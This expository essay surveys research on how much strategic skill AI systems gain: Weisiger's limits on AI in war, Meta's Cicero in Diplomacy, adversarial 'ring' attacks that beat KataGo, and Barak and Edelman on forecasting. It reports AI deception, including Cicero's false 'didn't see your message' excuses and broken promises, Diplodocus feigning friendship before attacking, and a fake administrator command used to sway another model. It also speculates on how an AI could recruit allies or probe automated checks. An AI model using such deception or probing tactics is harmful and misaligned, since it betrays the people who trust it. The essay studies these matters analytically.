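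The comparison leaves out how anyone would know that the plan is good. AlphaGo could simulate what might follow move 37 before choosing it, but nobody could test Grant's plan that way, and people judge reckless plans more kindly when they work. Sherman went along with the plan because he knew and trusted Grant.

As a substitute for understanding a recommendation, Hill and Blair would give the same problem to several independently developed AI systems and act only if the systems agree, as artillery crews compare separate calculations before firing. If the systems disagree, a human would step in. This should catch many ordinary errors. But systems trained on the same histories and similar simulators may share a blind spot, as AlphaStar's copies did, and then they will agree on a mistake. A commander may also get only one attempt at a campaign, whereas artillery crews can see where a shell lands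 and adjust their aim.

According to the foreword to *Fighting with Data* (US Army War College Press, 2026), an advantage will come from well-designed teams of people and machines, not from replacing military judgment with faster computation. The foreword was written with AI assistance, according to its own note.

### France, 1940

Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks that even an AI with excellent judgment would win less than people expect. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025) supposes that one country develops artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. He argues that opponents in war learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant share of the time.

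Weisiger's main example is the German conquest of France. In May 1940 a German attack on the Low Countries drew the best Allied forces north, while most of the German armour came through the Ardennes and cut them off. France signed an armistice six weeks after the invasion began. Weisiger points out that the plan was very risky. If the Allied generals had understood it sooner and sent forces back towards the Ardennes, they might have encircled the attackers. An AI might have found the best plan available to Germany, but that plan could still have failed.

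A small game makes the argument more exact. The figures are invented chances of a German victory:

| | Allies send their reserve north | Allies keep it behind the Ardennes |
|---|---|---|
| Main attack through the Ardennes | 80% | 20% |
| Main attack through the Low Countries | 30% | 50% |

If the Allies choose at random and send the reserve north three times in eight, each German plan succeeds 42.5% of the time. Greater strategic skill therefore doesn't help the Germans unless they can find out what the Allies have chosen. Ann and Bob had the same kind of protection in the poker example.

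Now suppose a planner studies the Allies and works out that they will send the reserve north nine times in ten. The attack through the Ardennes then succeeds 74% of the time. Good judgment helps here because the opponent is predictable, as the real Allies were after preparing for months to advance into Belgium. Armies struggle to randomise because they have to build depots, train for a particular plan and agree it with their allies. Weisiger is right that unpredictable opponents limit how much a clever planner can gain, but he probably overestimates how unpredictable opponents can be.

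Even with a 74% chance of winning, the planner loses about one time in four, and a loss could destroy its army. A country that wants to dominate the world also has to win more than once, and the chance of winning three such gambles in a row is only about 41%. Germany defeated France in 1940, but its invasion of the Soviet Union a year later failed. The planner could wait for better odds, but its rivals would use that time to prepare.

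### Defences, bombs and numbers

Weisiger's next limit is defence. Massed troops are easily destroyed on a modern battlefield, so defenders spread out, hide and give up ground to gain time. He writes that "all the intelligence in the world cannot reason around a well-prepared defense". France did have a well-prepared defence in 1940, the Maginot Line, but it didn't cover the whole front, so a clever plan could work, and the main German attack went round it. There may be fewer such gaps today, and a cheap drone would probably spot a column like the German one in the Ardennes. An AI could find the route through a good defence with the fewest losses, but Weisiger expects those losses to be heavy even so.

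He makes a similar argument about speed. AI-directed drone swarms might overwhelm a local defence, but the defenders would then adapt, as both sides in Ukraine have done with jamming and simple netting. Armies also lose front-line equipment quickly, so even one with a brilliant AI can attack only as fast as its factories replace the drones.

He thinks cyber-attack is the area where AI could most plausibly outperform people by a wide margin. Even there, he says, an AI has no reliable way into systems that are physically disconnected from outside networks. Such systems can be breached, as when the Stuxnet virus reached disconnected computers at an Iranian nuclear site, probably on a USB stick, but getting into one site is very different from disabling a whole country.

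Nuclear weapons set the firmest limit. If an AI helped a country find and destroy 99% of a rival's 200 warheads, the remaining two could still destroy two cities. Weisiger finds it almost impossible to imagine rational leaders attempting such a strike while warheads remain easier to hide than to find. If France had had nuclear weapons in 1940, Germany's plan could have worked perfectly on the ground and still ended in catastrophe for Germany.

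The argument about gambles applies mainly to a side without a large material lead. In 1940 the two sides were roughly equal on land, where the Allies had as many tanks as Germany or more, so Germany had to choose one main attack and deceive the Allies about it. With twice the forces, it might have attacked in strength on both routes, and the Allies' choice would have mattered much less. The arguments about defences and replacement drones also apply mainly to a side without such a lead, since a much richer army can absorb losses that would stop an equal one. Weisiger himself says that the gap between armies with advanced AI and unprepared ones would grow.

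The nuclear limit depends much less on conventional strength, though it could weaken if AI helped invent far better ways of finding or intercepting warheads. AI would then be winning through technology, which Bostrom treats as a separate power from strategizing. The political limit hardly depends on material strength. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Afghanistan and Iraq, but Weisiger notes that it couldn't impose the governments it wanted.

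Weisiger writes about a state that owns an AI and already has an army. An AI acting on its own behalf would start with no army, factories or warheads, so most of these limits would restrict it more severely. It would need people to work for it or take its side. Weisiger doubts that any message could persuade soldiers or citizens to act against their core interests. But people often form alliances without acting against those interests, and an ally only has to believe that the arrangement suits both sides.

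## 2022–2025: Cicero and negotiation in Diplomacy

An AI without an army would need to persuade people to take its side, and the board game Diplomacy tests a similar skill. Seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War. A player wins by holding 18 of the 34 supply centres. Each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs, then all reveal their orders at once. Promises aren't binding. A unit attacking alone can't dislodge an equally strong defender, but it can with support from another unit, which may belong to a different player. So a player has to persuade rivals to help her with moves they could use to attack her.

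### Copies make poor allies

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, explain why self-play alone was not enough for this game. Equilibrium play guarantees nothing with seven players, as in six-player poker, and Diplomacy adds the problem that copies of a program can settle into habits that people don't share. For example, if every copy attacks whenever a neighbour leaves a border undefended, no copy will leave one undefended, and the program will never learn that two human allies may leave their shared border undefended for years. The researchers had already seen something like this in the version without talks, where a self-play program that was superhuman in two-player games did badly in games with several humans.

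Language makes the problem worse. In earlier experiments, programs that learned to negotiate by talking to each other did well at their tasks but came to use language that people couldn't interpret. Because a program that has to persuade people must learn from them, Meta's team obtained 125,261 games played on the website webDiplomacy.net. About 40,000 of them included the players' conversations, which totaled nearly 13 million messages.

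### How Cicero chooses its orders

Cicero, the program they built, begins each turn by predicting what everyone else will do. A network trained on the human games looks at the board and the conversation so far and estimates how likely a person would be to give each possible set of orders. These estimates form a human-like policy, τ. Imitation alone is fragile, because the network can pick up accidental links between words and moves. Cicero therefore assumes that each player i is looking for a policy π_i that does well without straying far from the human-like one:

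U_i(π_i, π_−i) = u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ D_KL(π_i ‖ τ_i)

Here u_i is the player's expected value when the others follow their own policies, π_−i. The term D_KL, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π_i is from τ_i. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as the player puts more probability on orders that people rarely give. The number λ sets how much this matters. Cicero works out the policies by repeated approximation, and at each step a set of orders a gets a probability proportional to

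τ_i(a) · exp(Q_i(a) / λ)

where Q_i(a) is the expected value of those orders against the other players' current policies.

Suppose England has agreed to leave the English Channel, and human players keep their word after similar conversations 90% of the time. Keeping it would give England an expected 20% of the final score, while a surprise attack would give it 25%. With λ at 0.5, the formula gives an 11% chance of an attack, just above the human rate of 10%. The chance rises to 23% with λ at 0.05 and 94% with λ at 0.01. As λ falls, the player relies less on what people usually do and more on which move has the higher expected score.

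Cicero uses a smaller λ for itself than for the other players, so it expects them to act on what they have said more than it does itself. It chooses the orders with the highest value of u + λ log τ, where λ is 0.003. In England's position, the λ log τ term would favor keeping the agreement by less than 0.007, while attacking would raise u by 0.05, so Cicero would attack.

The expected values come from self-play with the same kind of penalty for straying from human habits. The self-play games contained no conversation, because simulating it would have taken an enormous amount of computation. The researchers relied on the human games for indirect evidence of how talking changes what people do.

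Cicero therefore could simulate the board exactly but not the players, so it used records of human behaviour instead. This is closer to real negotiation than anything in poker or Stratego. But a foreign ministry's archives don't contain 40,000 negotiations that were held under the same rules and ended in a score.

### How it chooses its words

Cicero writes its messages with a language model of 2.7 billion parameters, trained first on text from the internet and then on Diplomacy conversations. With only this training, the model would just imitate the average player, so the researchers labelled each training message with the orders it seemed to be about, which they called its intent. During play, the planner supplies the intent, which consists of the orders Cicero currently plans to give and the orders it seeks from its partner, chosen from those the partner is reasonably likely to accept.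 For example, if the plan is to enter Bulgaria with Italy's help, the model writes a message asking Italy to support that move.

Cicero recalculates its plan every time it sends or receives a message. In one test position, Cicero, playing France, had just offered England a truce. When England accepted, Cicero put the chance of an English retreat at 85% and withdrew its own fleet. When England replied with hostility, Cicero put the chance of an English attack at about 90%, kept its armies on the coast to defend, and used the fleet to attack Edinburgh. When England agreed but also asked France to vacate two valuable territories, Cicero withdrew the fleet and kept its armies where they were.

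Several filters then check each message. Sixteen classifiers screen for nonsense; in a small test, they caught 83% of it. Other filters remove messages that don't fit the plan or that would lower Cicero's expected result, such as an honest note telling a neighbour where Cicero will attack. Experts rated 37% of the unfiltered messages as notably good by the standards of an average human player, compared with 21% for a language model that was given neither the plan nor the state of the board.

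### Forty games online

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 different people. Its average score was 25.8%, while its opponents' was 12.4%. Seven equally skilled players would average 14.3% each. Cicero ranked in the top tenth of those who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won a small tournament within the league.

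Players were anonymous and had five minutes to negotiate each turn. The site told its users that it took part in AI research, but nobody told Cicero's opponents that they were playing against a program. None of their messages during play suggested that they had noticed, although one player voiced a suspicion afterwards. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the time pressure helped Cicero go unnoticed, since it sometimes contradicted itself, as hurried people also do. Longer negotiations would have been harder for it.

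The original description of Cicero's play as human-level is the right one for the full game of Diplomacy. Cicero was clearly much better than its average opponent in the league, but one regular player finished above it, and the 40 quick games were not a match against the world's best. These results don't establish that Cicero plays at "superhuman levels", as *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) says of it and one other system that plays a form of Diplomacy.

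### Tactics or persuasion

A high score doesn't show whether Cicero won by negotiating or by giving better orders. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to separate the two. They ran 24 new games in which two to four people, recruited from Diplomacy forums, played against copies of Cicero that filled the other seats. This time the players knew that some of their opponents were programs.

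Copies of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. They held 99 of the 168 seats, so if all players were equally good, they would be expected to win about 14 games, and the chance of winning 20 or more would be about 1%. Cicero won from about 20% of its seats, and humans from at most 6% of theirs. The copies may also have suited one another as allies, which would have helped them against the people, but the gap is large enough that superior play is the most likely explanation. Cicero finished with an average of almost eight supply centres when playing Austria, while people averaged one.

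To measure persuasion, the researchers asked the human players to enter their intended orders before negotiations began, and read Cicero's intentions from its internal plan. If someone then suggested a move that the recipient had not planned, and the recipient made it, the suggestion counted as a success. Humans and Cicero made suggestions at about the same rate, in roughly 8% of their messages. They succeeded this often:

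| | Recipient is human | Recipient is Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Human makes the suggestion | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Cicero makes the suggestion | 10.9% | 7.0% |

People were therefore about twice as likely to follow a suggestion from another person as one from Cicero. Part of the difference may be due to distrust of machines rather than poor persuasion. The players had reason to look for programs, and by the end of a game they could usually tell which opponents were Cicero. In the 2022 league, the players didn't know which opponent was Cicero, but nobody measured persuasion. The figures therefore show that Cicero was weak at persuading people who were wary of programs, and it may have done better with people who thought it was human.

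Wongkamjan and colleagues also tested how much Cicero's messages helped when it played only against copies of itself. In each of 180 games, three of the seven copies could communicate and four could not. Depending on the game, the three exchanged ordinary messages, messages stripped down to proposed moves, or random messages from old games. The best kind of communication added only 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages, a difference too small to distinguish from zero, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

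This result fits the view that Cicero wins by tactics, but copies of Cicero are the players least affected by its suggestions. Nobody tested a silent Cicero against people who could all talk to each other, and who might well have agreed to attack it first.

Human players who negotiate more tend to do better. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a language model to label the tactics in human players' messages, such as discussing moves, building rapport and apologising. All eight tactics correlated with gains in supply centres in the same game year. Discussing moves had the strongest correlation, 0.24, which corresponds to only about 6% of the variation in gains. The direction of the effect is also uncertain, because more people may want to talk to a player who is already doing well.

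### "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time"

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to, but Cross (2026) claims in *AI Agents Deceived Players to Reach Diplomacy Top 10%* that it learned to make promises it never intended to keep.

Cicero based its messages about the current turn on the orders it planned to give at that moment. If it was about to attack an ally, honest messages would have revealed the attack, so the filter removed them and Cicero sent nothing. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, gives this account in *AI Finds A Way*. He adds that the honesty had a strategic purpose, because each lie in Diplomacy makes the victim less likely to believe the next message.

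This honesty had several gaps. Cicero could make a sincere offer, change its plan after hearing from another player, and not mention the change. In a test, the filter for messages that contradicted the plan missed about a third of them. The planner also chose orders only for the current turn. When Cicero talked about later turns, the intended orders came from a model that imitated people, so a promise of friendship next year was the sort of thing a person would say at that point, and Cicero had no plan to either keep or break it.

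Zijlstra also describes Cicero making false excuses, which is harder to defend. After ignoring an ally and making a move the ally would dislike, Cicero quite often opened the next round of talks by apologising and saying it hadn't seen the message in time. Zijlstra thinks it copied the excuse from the human games, where people often say it after a silence. The filters didn't catch the excuse because they compared messages with Cicero's planned moves, and this was a claim about the past. Players often forgave Cicero and went on cooperating, at least the first time.

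"Largely honest" is therefore a fair description of what Cicero said about its immediate plans, but too kind to its conduct as a whole. Cross's charge that Cicero made promises it never intended to keep is too harsh. It implies that Cicero had intentions for later turns, and it had none, though that difference would matter little to a player who had left a border open because of such a promise.

The 2024 games are also inconclusive. Wongkamjan and colleagues' software flagged broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of people's messages to each other, but only about half of the flagged cases were actual broken commitments. Players suspected that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, twice the rate for messages from humans, but they were poor at detecting lies. Of the 45 lies that players admitted telling one another, the recipients spotted five.

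A program can also mislead people without using words. Diplodocus, Meta's program for the version of Diplomacy without talks, once played Italy while Zijlstra played Austria. Early in the game it occupied one of his home supply centres, which players normally treat as an act of war. It then repeatedly supported his units with orders that had no tactical use, and he took them as an offer of friendship. When he began to cooperate and left himself a little exposed, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

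Diplodocus and Cicero earned trust within a single game and then used it up. Cicero's excuse stopped working when Cicero repeated it to the same person, and Bakhtin and colleagues say that Cicero did not model how its messages would affect relationships over the rest of the game. Governments and companies deal with the same partners for decades, and those partners share information with each other. A negotiator who behaved like Cicero would probably do well in its first few deals and then find that partners insisted on written agreements.

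### General language models at the same table

Cicero needed tens of thousands of human conversations and a planner built for Diplomacy. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) tested whether general language models could play the full game without special training. Their software describes the board in words and lists every legal order. Each turn, the model negotiates for three rounds and then writes its orders.

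To make the results comparable, the tested model always played France, and six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small, played the other countries. Each model played 20 games, which ended in 1925 at the latest. It scored a point for each year it survived and each supply centre it held, with a bonus for winning early. OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2 points, just ahead of Kimi-K2 with 40.6, and the small model Gemma-3-12B came last with 29.4. Surviving to the end is worth 25 points, so Gemma-3-12B typically stayed alive with a handful of centres. The order at the top is uncertain because the top scores had margins of error of about three points.

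Between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid, even though the models were given a list of legal ones. Many models also left their units standing still. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to demand aggression, Devstral-Small's win rate as France rose from 30% to 90%. A model whose results depend so heavily on its instructions is not yet a very independent strategist, though the experiment also shows that a low score can reflect poor instructions as much as poor ability.

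The models broke between 35% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51% (Kimi-K2) of their promises, according to another language model that acted as judge. These rates can't be compared with Cicero's 0.76%, which is a share of all messages, not of promises. The judge also counted failures to act as betrayals, so the rates can include mistakes, such as promising support and then writing an invalid order.

Negotiating did not always help the stronger player. Without negotiation, o3 scored 3.1 points more than Kimi-K2, but with negotiation its lead was only 0.65 points, which could easily be due to chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations with its neighbours made it reluctant to take their territory.

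A language model can also learn Diplomacy's tactics with special training. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained one to play the version without negotiation. A player with ten units and 26 options for each has about 140 trillion possible combinations of orders, so DipLLM chooses orders one unit at a time, taking into account those it has already chosen. It learned from games played by an older program, using move values computed by a search much like Cicero's.

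In games among five programs, DipLLM scored 23.0% and Cicero 20.8%, with neither searching ahead. DipLLM also won more than its share of games against six copies of Cicero that did search. It used an estimated 1.5% as much training data as Cicero, based on computing use. Against an older program, the same language model without special training scored 0.2% when it chose all its orders at once and 9.9% when it chose them one at a time. Adding the training raised the second score to 29.4%. General knowledge of language helped DipLLM learn the game from less data, but its strategic skill still came from a method designed for Diplomacy.

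Neither of these 2025 studies included human opponents. Wongkamjan and colleagues' games appear to be the latest published matches of full Diplomacy between a program and people, and they used Cicero, which dates from 2022. Much stronger general models have appeared since, but nobody seems to have published a comparable test of them.

The nearest recent evidence comes from Blood on the Clocktower, a game in which a secret team of evil players tries to kill the others before they can identify its leader. Patel (2026) had current models play it in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*. He describes brilliant joint schemes and quick, inventive bluffing, but limited long-range strategy. However, the models were deceiving other models, which can be much easier than deceiving people. In one of Duffy and colleagues' Diplomacy experiments, the most effective way to win over a hostile model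 was to send it a fake command from an administrator, which worked 31% of the time, though few human players would change sides because of such a message.

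## 2022–2026: superhuman Go programs that amateurs can beat

The best Go programs have been far ahead of human champions since 2017, but a trick that would never work on a person can beat one. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download. The opponent won 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting but lost to human beginners.

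### Practice against a frozen copy

KataGo learned by self-play, much as AlphaZero did. Wang and colleagues instead trained their attacker against a fixed version of KataGo that did not learn from the games. The attacker's network started with random parameters and trained only on its own moves, because imitating KataGo's moves would have produced another KataGo. AlphaZero's search assumes that the opponent chooses moves as AlphaZero does, whereas the attacker's search ran the position through KataGo's own network whenever it was KataGo's turn and used the move that came out. The researchers could run that network on any position, but the attack did not use its parameters.

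A player that moves at random loses every game to KataGo and learns very little, so the attacker began against early, weak versions and moved to a stronger one whenever it won more than half its games. The researchers then gradually increased how deeply KataGo searched.

The first attacker had an almost silly trick. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and this attacker induced KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching, and its training took 0.13% of the computing that KataGo's had. The researchers blocked the trick with a rule against passing too early, and the attacker then lost 1,000 games out of 1,000. But when they repeated the training against the patched program, they got an attacker with a much better trick, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. These are its results against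 KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo passes the best humans at around 128 simulations per move. More search clearly helps, but not enough to be a practical defence. Ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, and in five positions from games that KataGo had lost, it still chose a losing move after a billion.

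The attacker is still a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and in more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked at about novice level. So beginners beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats world champions, who beat beginners. StarCraft strategies can form similar circles, but some researchers had argued that such circles mostly disappear among very strong players of games like Go.

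### The ring

Stones of one colour that are next to each other form a group, and a player captures a group by filling the last empty point beside it. A black group can form a ring, with a few white stones in the hole and more white stones around the outside. If White fills every empty point that touches the ring, Black loses all of it. KataGo often fails to predict this capture, which people can easily see coming.

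Wang and colleagues describe a typical game against KataGo. The attacker opened so badly that KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90% before move 10. At move 20 the attacker started building a small square of four stones in one quarter of the board. By normal standards these stones were dead, meaning that the attacker could not save them. KataGo surrounded them with a ring of its own stones. From move 74 the attacker surrounded the ring in turn, which took more than a hundred moves. Until the attacker's move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move and stayed far ahead, but it played elsewhere. The researchers think someone who had played for only a few months might have found the saving move. In these games KataGo's estimated chance of winning is typically above 99% until just before the ring is captured, often until one move before.

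David Wu, who created KataGo, offered an explanation in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network is convolutional, so at each step of its calculation every point on the board exchanges information only with its neighbours. To count the empty points beside a large group, the network probably passes running totals from stone to stone. This works for a chain of stones, but in a ring a total can go all the way round and count the same points again, so a ring with five empty points left might look as safe as one with ten. Wu guessed that large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, so training did little to correct the mistake.

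He was more than 70% confident in this account. He also found that KataGo often evaluated a position correctly once he edited it to break the ring, even if he left the rest of the tactical situation unchanged. This is good evidence that the ring causes the error, whatever the mechanism inside the network.

### Pelrine's games

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the research team, studied the attacker's games and learned to use the trick himself, without a computer's help during play. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) dates his first win over KataGo to 2022. In his best-known result, reported in PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI in possibly the most complex board*, he won 14 of 15 games against a customised KataGo, the strongest program then available on its server, which was run by somebody outside the team. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones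 at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

A match in July 2026 shows roughly how strong KataGo is against ordinary good play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, started each game with a two-stone handicap in his favour and won two games out of three, which PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* treated as a historic result. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), the handicap was worth about 17 points, and Shin had five hours per game while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. In the second game he used a long, well-known opening sequence to settle part of the board early, then defended his lead.

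The world's best player needed two extra stones to compete with KataGo, while an amateur who knew the ring attack could give it nine. The difference is enormous, although the results can't be placed on a single scale because the two programs were not the same and KataGo had trained against the attack by 2026.

The Chinese report also mentions that when such a program leaves a group undefended, human opponents assume it can answer an attack. This reasonable assumption may help explain why the weakness went unnoticed for so long. Professionals and enthusiasts had been using KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the ring before them.

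Wu told Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". If W(o) is a program's chance of beating opponent o, and P(o) is the share of its games played against that opponent, then

average strength = Σ_o P(o) · W(o)
worst-case strength = the lowest W(o) for any opponent o

Suppose a program wins 99.9% of its games against ordinary opponents, but one opponent in a thousand knows a trick that beats it 97% of the time. The program still wins 99.8% of its games on average, but in the worst case, against an opponent who knows the trick, it wins only 3%. Ratings and tournaments measure something close to the average. In a war or a trade dispute, the worst case matters more because the other side can look for a similar trick.

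### Repairs

KataGo's developers began working on a fix in December 2022. They started a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which a ring attack was already under way. By May 2023 the original attacker almost never won. After Wang and colleagues trained it further against the repaired program, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two other repairs. In one, they trained an attacker against the program, then trained the program against that attacker, and repeated this nine times. In the other, they built a new program around a vision transformer, a kind of network in which distant points can exchange information directly. If Wu was right to blame the passing of messages between neighbours, this should have helped.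 They then trained new attackers against every repaired program:

| Repaired program | Simulations per move | New attack | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | "Gift" | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Ring | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | Ring | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | Ring | 56% |
| After nine rounds of repair | 65,536 | Ring | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | Ring | 78% |

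In the new "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly let the attacker capture two stones. A rule against repeating an earlier position then stopped KataGo from capturing one stone in return, which brought one of the attacker's dead groups back to life.

The nine rounds did help the final program, which beat all the earlier attackers in the series almost every time. Another new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the program's training compute, won 81% of games at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096. The repaired program lost some ordinary skill, and was beaten in about two games in three by the version of KataGo it started from. Most of the attacks that still worked were small variations on the ring, and people find these variations no harder to stop than the original.

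The result for the vision transformer needs some care, because that program was weaker than KataGo and had less training than its attacker. But it was still vulnerable to the ring. Even the original attacker, which had never played against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 simulations. This is evidence that convolutional networks are not the only cause. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combined the two designs, and Tseng and colleagues describe the result as more robust but still vulnerable. They suspect that self-play itself is a cause, because copies of a program share its blind spots. DeepMind built AlphaStar's exploiters to solve this problem.

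Wu doubts that the variations mean much. Commenting on *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary, he pointed out that several of the supposedly different attacks, including the one on the transformer, still target a ring. On this view, KataGo has one persistent flaw and perhaps a few others, rather than an endless supply. That is a fair correction, but it is hardly reassuring that a program could train on so many rings without learning what they are.

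Research on other games has made both attack and defence easier. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, which looks for situations in which a program plays badly. It doesn't train an attacker, so it needs much less computation. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) deals with games that involve cooperation, where an attacker can ruin its partner's score by refusing to play properly. Its method requires attackers to act in their own interest, which exposes more useful weaknesses, and programs trained against these attackers became more robust. However, these were small games, and Go had also looked like a favourable case for defence.

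### Who gets to practise

Tseng and colleagues argue that if programs this strong can't be made robust in Go, with its narrow choice of moves and clear winner, robustness will probably be harder to achieve in open-ended tasks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. A more basic objection is that the attacker played about a million games against an opponent that never changed. One commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* imagined practising millions of times against a perfect simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, and doubted whether a win after that would really be yours. The post had already argued that studying an opponent with a computer is ordinary preparation, and that the score doesn't record where a player's knowledge came from. Its author replied to the commenter that a player would still have to learn the computer's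 insights and work out how to apply them during the game.

For real conflict, the author seems right about the score, but the objection raises a practical problem, since an enemy may not be able to get a copy of the system. A similar system may be enough, though. Without further training, the attacker that had practised on KataGo won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero, another superhuman program, and 5 of 142 against a third, ELF OpenGo. Pelrine did better by hand, beating Leela Zero when it ran 100,000 simulations per move. An enemy could therefore look for weaknesses in a public system and try them on a secret one of similar design.

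It matters more that the copy of KataGo was frozen, so it was as easy to trick in Pelrine's fifteenth game as in his first. A human professional would have studied the ring between games. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes few resources compared with finding the attack. They suggest defences that update the program while an attacker is still learning, but they didn't test any. Such a defence would be of little use if the first defeat were final.

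All this favours people facing an AI if they have a copy of it. A developer can test its own system as often as its resources allow, and a trick that works on one copy should work on all of them. But in Go, winning the game showed that an attack had worked. People testing an AI's plans for a trade dispute would need some way to tell a blunder from a brilliant move that they didn't understand. They would also need good tools, since human players had three years with KataGo and missed the ring, which another program found. Some of the newer attacks are also hard for people to use. *Adversarial policies in Go* includes a 2024 game in which Pelrine repeated one by hand against KataGo without search, and notes that the attack requires more and more precision as KataGo searches deeper.

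An AI facing a human institution would have more trouble practising. It can't copy a finance ministry, and if it built a model of one from records, as Cicero's developers did with Diplomacy players, it might exploit mistakes that only the model makes. Officials also have different blind spots, and they warn each other after someone tricks them. The exceptions are the parts of institutions that behave like a frozen program, such as an automatic check on loan applications or customs rules that change once a year. An AI could send in thousands of slightly different applications and learn which ones get through. A ministry that replaced its clerks with copies of a single model would also be exposed, because anyone who could rent that model could practise on it first.

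## 2022–2026: how much better strategy is worth

Suppose developers removed blind spots like the ring and built an AI that planned better than any person. Barak and Edelman, two computer scientists, argued in November 2022 that better plans would be worth rather little in running a company or a country over many years. Their critics mostly replied that an AI could be dangerous without better plans. Neither side had much data, and the closest thing to a measurement comes from handicap chess.

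### Forecasts that run out

To choose between two plans, a planner has to predict where each will lead. Over a short horizon, a sophisticated model predicts much better than a rule of thumb. As the horizon grows, so do the model's errors, until the rule of thumb does just as well. For example, a supercomputer predicts tomorrow's rain far better than an almanac does, but for a particular day three months away, neither does much better than the seasonal average. Barak and Edelman think the same is true of companies and countries, because their future depends on large numbers of people who are hard to predict and who react to one another.

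They call such systems chaotic, meaning that small differences at the start grow into large ones. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every month. After t months,

error = initial error × 2^t

If errors double every month, a planner whose information is a thousand times more accurate than her rival's can see about ten months further ahead, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. The returns diminish steeply, since seeing another ten months ahead would take information a million times more accurate. But in a tariff dispute, a government that knew in January what its rival would do in October could benefit greatly. The argument's strength depends on how fast errors grow in politics, and the essay gives no figure for this. One way to estimate it is to use forecasting contests, which record how accuracy falls as forecasts reach further ahead.

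One commenter on the essay objected that much of what a planner cares about isn't chaotic. Wealth and technology have grown for centuries without settling to an average, so a planner can aim for more of both without predicting every event on the way. Barak replied that simple rules already capture the predictable part of the future, and that the rest is noise in the long run. This is a good answer for steady growth, because following a rule such as "build more factories than your rival" doesn't take exceptional intelligence. It is less convincing for new technology, since governments in 1938 had no simple rule for identifying which physics experiments would lead to a bomb.

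### Doctors, mayors and chief executives

Barak and Edelman also looked for evidence among people. If long-range decisions rewarded intelligence most, the most intelligent people should be in charge. They used a study by Dal Bó and colleagues that gives average scores on the Swedish army's entrance tests for men who later entered various occupations. The standard deviation in this table measures how spread out the scores are, and about one person in six scores more than one standard deviation above the average.

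| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above average | Yearly earnings, thousand kronor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
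| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |

The heads of large firms earned three times as much as doctors but scored lower. Barak and Edelman argue that if quick information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above average.

The test could not have detected that. Its scale runs from 1 to 9, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of about 2, so even a perfect score is only about two standard deviations above average. The comparison with doctors doesn't have this problem, but another explanation for it is that medical schools select students by their grades, while mayors don't have to pass an exam. The chief executives' scores also rise with the size of the firm. A large firm presumably has more people to manage and plans further ahead, so on Barak and Edelman's account its head should need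 intelligence less.

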